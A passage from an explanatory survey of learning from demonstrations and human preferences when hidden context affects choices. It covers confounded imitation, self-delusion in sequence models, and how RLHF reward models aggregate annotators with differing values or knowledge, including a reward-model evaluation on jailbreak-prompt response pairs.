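The learner should reproduce the effect of $u_t$ on the price but not the effect of costs. It should use the history $h_t$ of states and actions to guess $u_t$, because last week's prices may reveal that it is holiday season. But those prices also reflect last week's costs. If high costs persist, a learner that simply predicts today's price from the history will copy their effect as if the expert had chosen it.

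Shao and colleagues assume that noise from $k$ or more steps ago is unrelated to today's. If the learner predicts only from the older history $h_{t-k}$, today's noise averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid h_{t-k}]=\mathbb{E}[\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}],\qquad \pi_h(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t,u_t)\mid h_t].$$

The older history is what economists call an instrument, a variable that helps predict the learner's input but is unrelated to the noise. The algorithm learns to simulate the last $k$ steps from the older history and then fits $\pi_h$ to the simulated histories.

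With 40 recorded trajectories of 500 steps, this method came closest to the expert in a simulated ticket market. Ordinary copying did little better than random behaviour, with or without the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored what only the expert saw did better than copying but worse than this method. Results were similar for three simulated walking or running bodies whose target speed only the expert could see. This method lost most of its advantage when the noise in the ticket market lasted 20 steps, because events that long ago revealed little about current demand.

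The policy $\pi_h$ averages what the expert might do. Averaging is reasonable for a price, but if the two doors are 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right, the average direction is straight ahead, into the wall. Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward their learner can lose. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps and includes a term for how much of $u_t$ the history leaves unknown, which more data can't remove. They also assume that the noise is added to the action, and they warn that this is often unrealistic in healthcare.

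### Earlier observations as proxies

Sometimes the data include rewards or outcomes, and the aim is to plan better rather than to infer what the expert wanted. Hidden information can still bias the results, for example when sicker patients get a different treatment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) corrects for this bias within a maximum-causal-entropy model by using earlier observations as proxies for the hidden context.

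Let $Y_t$ be the health state that the learner sees, and let $S_t$ combine it with the hidden context. For a given treatment $u_t$,

$$P(Y_t\mid Y_{t-1},u_t)=P(Y_t\mid S_t,u_t)\,P(S_t\mid Y_{t-1},u_t),$$

where each term is a table of probabilities and the right-hand side is a matrix product. The learner can estimate the table on the left. If the tables are invertible, it can combine such equations over time so that the hidden tables cancel, which leaves the expected reward in terms of things it can observe. The method fails if the context changes at random at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about it. It couldn't have helped with the blood-pressure example either, since that database recorded no rewards.

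Venkatesh and Malikopoulos simulated a clinic with four health states, three treatments and two risk profiles. A policy based on the corrected model earned about 1.4% more than one based on simple averages, and the corrected model also predicted patients' progress better two or more steps ahead. But the proof doesn't seem to cover this clinic, because it needs the table that relates combinations of health and risk to observed health states to have an inverse. Only a square table can have one, and this table relates eight combinations to four states.

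### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A robot that acts without knowing the context can also mistake its own action for evidence about that context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a version of the two-door example in which boxes contain a prize or a frog. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns from recordings of an expert who always opens the box with the prize. When the model acts on its own predictions, it has to pick a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

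The error is easy to see in the formulas. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the model that makes this mistake calculates

$$P(z\mid a,o)\propto P(z)\,P(a\mid z)\,P(o\mid z,a),$$

when it should calculate

$$P(z\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(z)\,P(o\mid z,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, an action whose choice did not depend on the hidden context $z$. The factor $P(a\mid z)$ is evidence about $z$ when an expert who knows $z$ chose the action, but not when the learner chose it without knowing $z$.

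Suppose carers start with the weaker arm 90% of the time, and a robot that can't tell which arm is weaker starts with the left by chance. The patient then winces, which happens 30% of the time if the left arm is weaker and 70% of the time if the right is. The correct probability that the left arm is weaker is 30%, so the robot should probably switch. If it counts its own choice as evidence, it gets $0.9\times0.3/(0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7)$, or 79%, and continues with the left arm. The error can also build up. After three independent choices of this kind that all favour the left, and no feedback, the robot would be more than 99% sure that the left arm is weaker. Javdani and colleagues avoided a similar problem with their robot arm by counting only the user's inputs as evidence.

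The same mistake occurs when a designer asks a sequence model for behaviour that leads to a good result. If the model assumes the patient will soon be dressed, it infers that the patient is probably flexible, and the robot pulls as it would on a flexible patient. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing the goal is an action, so it should not count as evidence about the hidden context.

Their remedy is to treat the learner's past actions as interventions and its observations as evidence. The learner can draw a context at random from its current probabilities, act as the expert would in that context, and update on what happens. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for learning by trial and error, and under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy. If the prize stays behind the same door, one wrong guess is enough. But the learner needs a model of how the hidden context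 affects the expert, which recordings of actions and observations alone don't supply. The problem is milder when the observations make the context obvious, because the learner's own actions then don't change its beliefs about the context.

Training can also help. Ortega and colleagues show that a learner can acquire the right behaviour from counterfactual feedback, which tells it what the expert would have done and not just what someone did. For example, an expert could watch the robot dress a patient and name the better action at each step. Shao and colleagues note that such methods can deal with hidden information, but that in many settings no expert is available to give the feedback.

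Neither remedy would teach the learner to listen at the door. An expert who can see the prize would name the right door, and a learner that imitates such an expert with a randomly drawn context would walk straight to a door. To discover that listening is worthwhile, the learner has to plan with its own limited view and find out the penalty for listening from some other source.

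## People whose preferences depend on unrecorded context

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It fits a reward model to their choices and then trains a chatbot to earn a high reward. These people, usually called annotators, are the demonstrators, and each choice is a demonstration with a single action.

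An annotator's choice may depend on what they value, what they know about the subject and what instructions they received. The reward model normally learns only from the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call everything else that affected the choice hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly harms the students who needed to know about it.

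In their model, the utility of answer $a$ is $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. If people always choose the answer they like better, the share who choose $a$ over $b$ is

$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties split evenly. The learner fits one score $r(a)$ to each answer using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax policy for two actions:

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

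### Why the learned reward counts wins

Suppose the learner has unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. The log-likelihood is concave, and setting its derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b).$$

This is feature matching again, with the number of wins as the feature. The model has to reproduce each answer's share of wins, and in the model an answer with a higher score always wins more often. Ranking answers by learned score is therefore the same as ranking them by how often they won, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result for learning with hidden context, including when the learner adds a small penalty on large scores.

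Suppose 60% of annotators assign utilities of 10, 1 and 0 to answers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the other 40% assign 0, 1 and 0.5. Answer $a$ beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer $b$ beats $a$ only 40% of the time, but it beats $c$ every time.

| Answer | Average utility | Share of comparisons won | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| b | 1 | 70% | 0.31 |
| c | 0.2 | 20% | −1.24 |

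The learner ranks $b$ first, although most people prefer $a$ and the average utility of $a$ is six times that of $b$. The fitted model predicts that people choose $b$ over $a$ 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

Without $c$ in the data, $a$ would come first. The learned order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data, and in RLHF those usually come from the language model itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on how the company samples answers and fits the model.

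Annotators also have a reason to misreport. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer $c$ to $b$, then $b$ would win only 40% of its comparisons and $a$ would come first. $a$ would still come first if only slightly more than a third of them did this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover average utilities from comparisons. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone. If the other is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the rest, it is better on average. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, it is worse on average. The comparisons split evenly in both cases.

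These results assume that people never choose the answer they like less. If their choices follow the softmax rule, someone with a weak preference chooses less consistently than someone with a strong one, so the data contain some evidence of how strong preferences are. In the three-answer example, $a$ would then win 73% of its comparisons, $b$ 49% and $c$ 28%, and ordinary preference learning would get the order right. But the data reveal little about differences between strong preferences, because someone who values $a$ at 10 and someone who values it at 100 would both choose it almost every time.

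*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss from learning this way by dividing the best achievable average utility by the trained policy's average utility. This ratio is 6 in the example without noise. The possible losses are much smaller when choices are probabilistic.

### Learning a range of utilities for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which estimates a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$. It fits both by maximizing the probability of the observed choices, where

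$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities. A summary measure shows how much of the variation in utility comes from the answers themselves:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

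A low $r^2$ suggests that hidden context matters a lot. The learner can also score each answer cautiously, using the first percentile of its distribution, which is $\mu-2.33s$ in the normal version. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 then gets −0.33, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 0.53.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Combining the two parts hides which objective the annotator was using. This caused little trouble at first, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective.

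They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response was safe and the other was harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Method | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
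| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring with the categorical version reduced the number of harmful choices from 47 to 25 and lowered accuracy by two points. Estimating a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary method when they used the mean. The normal version did detect the hidden objective, since its $r^2$ was 0.53 for the combined data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The relabelling also made the hidden context stronger than in the original data, so 25.1% is not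 an estimate of how much harm the original mixture causes.

Cautious scoring suits this problem because an answer that is helpful but harmful should lose, but it is less suitable when people have different tastes. In the three-answer example, the normal version can match the comparisons as closely as we like by giving $a$ the highest mean and a large standard deviation, and giving $b$ and $c$ small standard deviations. Under cautious scoring, $a$ then loses because 40% of annotators dislike it, and $b$ comes first again.

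### Sorting annotators into types

DPL estimates how much utilities vary, but not what any particular person wants. If the data show which comparisons came from the same annotator, the learner can use a mixture of types, as economists did with the cola-buying households.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a version of EM with hard assignments, which repeatedly assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains all their choices and refits each reward model to its annotators. They then train one chatbot to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off. In their main experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model predicted both groups' choices about equally well when the groups were the same size. When one group was ten times larger, its accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority,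 which is worse than guessing.

Given the number of groups, EM sorted all 60 simulated annotators correctly within four rounds. The max-min chatbot's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward on unequal groups did much worse for the minority. But EM seems to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with a chatbot trained with a single reward on equal groups, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. On two other pairs of groups, the max-min chatbot beat this baseline by 1 to 3 points. Each test used only 50 prompts.

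Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use soft assignments, which give each annotator a probability of belonging to each type, such as 70% for one and 30% for another. Their method combines expectation-maximization (EM) with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The M-step trains one language model per type and weights each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. Chidambaram et al. warn that the result is sensitive to the starting point, as with other uses of EM.

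Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaces the list of types with a code, a short list of numbers $z$ that can vary continuously. One neural network, the encoder, reads several comparisons by the same annotator and outputs a distribution $q(z)$. A second network computes the reward of an answer given the code. Training maximizes

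$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards codes that help predict the annotator's choices. The second penalizes the distance between $q$ and a fixed prior $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from memorizing. The encoder serves as the E-step and can produce a code for a new user from a few answers without any refitting.

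### Types still have to share a chatbot

Knowing the types doesn't settle which answer a shared chatbot should give. In the three-answer example, even a learner that knew both groups' utilities exactly would get different results from different rules:

| Rule | Answer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | a | 6 |
| Borda count | b | 1 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | b | 1 |
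| Smallest worst-case regret | a 90% of the time, b 10% | 5.5 |

The max-min rule chooses $b$ because $a$ and $c$ are each worth 0 to one of the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret, which is how much a group loses compared with always getting its favourite. The 60% lose 9 if they always get $b$, while the others lose 1 if they always get $a$. The losses balance at 0.9 each when the chatbot gives $a$ 90% of the time and $b$ otherwise.

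All of these rules except the Borda count compare utilities between people, but people's choices between answers may not reveal a common scale. Multiplying the smaller group's utilities by 20 would not change how its members rank the answers, but it would give $b$ the highest average utility. Poddar and colleagues had a similar problem when training policies on rewards with very different scales. They score each option by how often a given user would choose it over the others, which puts every user's scores between 0 and 1. These scores are a Borda count for each user, so averaging them across users would reproduce the Borda ranking.

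### One choice each is not enough

Suppose half of annotators have reward weights $\beta$ and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, $-\beta$. For any pair of answers whose features differ by $d$, the share who choose the first is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(\beta^\top d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-\beta^\top d)=\tfrac12 .$$

Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that one comparison per annotator cannot identify the types, however many annotators there are. The data would be the same if everyone had chosen at random.

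Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can be enough. Suppose the three answers have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for the first group and −2, 0 and 2 for the second. The first and third answers would each be picked by 44% of people, and the middle one by only 12%. If people chose at random, each answer would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from earlier work in econometrics. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, and that people's types don't affect which answers they see.

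Asking the same person twice also helps to separate lasting disagreement from random choice. If each group chooses its preferred answer 88% of the time, two answers by the same person to the same question agree 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone chooses at random. The covariance between the two answers is 0.144, which is also the variance across people in the probability of choosing the first answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that repeated questions identify how much of the disagreement is lasting. They also show that letting annotators decline to choose reveals how often a forced choice hides the lack of a preference. In practice, though, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

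Estimating each person's reward separately takes many more comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the number of comparisons must grow with the number of reward parameters, which is very large for a realistic model. A mixture needs fewer comparisons because people of the same type share a reward. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered two simulated annotators' preferences without knowing who made each choice, but the learner already had the correct model of how the two annotators behaved.

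### Rejecting an answer because it is false

All of these methods represent hidden context as a difference in utility, even when people actually differ in what they know. Suppose one answer is detailed but contains a false claim, and the other is short and correct. 30% of annotators know that the claim is false, and they all choose the short answer. Of the annotators who don't notice the error, 70% choose the detailed one, so it gets only 49% of all choices. If the reward model can't detect the error, it treats the experts' choices as a dislike of detail, and its estimate of how much people value detail falls from $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ to about −0.04.

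Sorting annotators into types could make this worse. The learner might conclude that the experts like short answers and give them short answers on every subject, while everyone else would keep getting the false claim. A chatbot can reasonably give different answers to people with different values, but if people differ in knowledge, it should usually give everyone the answer that the better-informed people would choose.

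The company could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. If an annotator accepts the detailed answer once someone has corrected the claim, the annotator objected to the claim, not the style. The company could also tell the other annotators about the error and ask them to choose again. Data on several subjects may help too, because a chemist who rejects false claims about chemistry might miss similar errors about history, whereas a dislike of detail should show up in both.

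Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted their labelling prompt from the instructions given to HH-RLHF's human annotators. The prompt includes instructions to fact-check specific claims and a warning against rewarding false ones. Two annotators with the same values could therefore disagree because only one of them checked the claims, and the comparison doesn't record which one did.

Some methods treat all disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has a true preference and uses EM to estimate it along with every annotator's accuracy. This would be a poor way to find a lone expert. Suppose four annotators repeatedly miss errors that a fifth spots. The data fit equally well whether the four are always right and the fifth always wrong, or the reverse. If EM starts from the majority's choices, it will treat the expert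 as unreliable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) objects to the assumption that each comparison has a single true preference, because annotators may legitimately prefer different answers.

### How much hidden context matters in practice

Annotators often disagree, at least on open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected judgments from many more annotators per item than the three or so in a typical dataset. For some pairs of responses, people's ratings were spread almost evenly across all the options. Scores from reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed or when the responses were similar in quality. These results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from values, knowledge or noise.

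How much a method seems to help depends heavily on the test data. Poddar and colleagues built two kinds of user from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on several qualities. One kind always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Their method predicted 74.7% of choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model and 49.6% for DPL. But they had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, and if two equally common users disagree about every pair, no shared reward can do better than 50%. With four kinds of user, who sometimes agreed, the accuracies were 61.5% and 53.5%.

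Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) got a much smaller improvement with simulated annotators who answered according to opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.0% for a single model and 73.5% for the mixture. Training a separate model for each country with the true labels gave only 74.0%, so there was little room for improvement.

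Another simulation used three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. For the opposite pair, the mixture was right 58.4% of the time with three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices. This fits the theory, but accuracy was much higher, at 76.0% and 77.3%, when the true types were known. For the third personality, a single model did better than either mixture.

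Learned codes can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning often put all the UltraFeedback users in one cluster and ignored the code, leaving a single reward for all of them. This happened even on a simple dataset about pets with an 8-billion-parameter language model, though a 3-billion-parameter model worked. They reduced the problem and improved predictions by creating an imaginary opposite for each annotator, with every choice reversed, and training the encoder to give each pair opposite codes.

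These experiments mostly use simulated annotators and small or older models, so they don't show how large the effects are when training today's leading chatbots. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies another approach, in which a single model infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons without assigning the person to a fixed type.

### The case for a single reward

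A company may have good reasons to use one reward for everyone. It often has only a few comparisons per annotator and may know nothing about a new user. Pooling the data also preserves any preference that everyone shares. If everyone prefers $b$ to $c$, then anyone who prefers $c$ to a third answer also prefers $b$ to that answer, so $b$ wins at least as often as $c$ against every other answer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to learn safety rules from people who otherwise want different things.

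A single reward can also rank answers correctly when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers in the same order as average utility if hidden context affects every answer like independent noise from the same distribution, and the noise meets a mild condition. That assumption is plausible for passing moods and careless mistakes, but not for the Pell Grant example, where the context affects one particular kind of answer.

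The Borda count has some appeal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over those with deep support. In the three-answer example, $b$ is everyone's first or second choice, while $a$ is the last choice of 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that maximizing average utility can give too much influence to people with extreme preferences.

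*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the best target for a single chatbot that must serve everyone is the average reward across types of user. Learning that average requires some information about the annotators, but even a little can help substantially. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) also uses a single model, but combines the comparisons differently because the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

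A single reward can still favor different answers for different people if the prompt includes the relevant context. If the college assistant's training prompts included the student's family income, the same reward model could learn to favor answers that include information about the Pell Grant for students who qualify and answers that omit it for the others.
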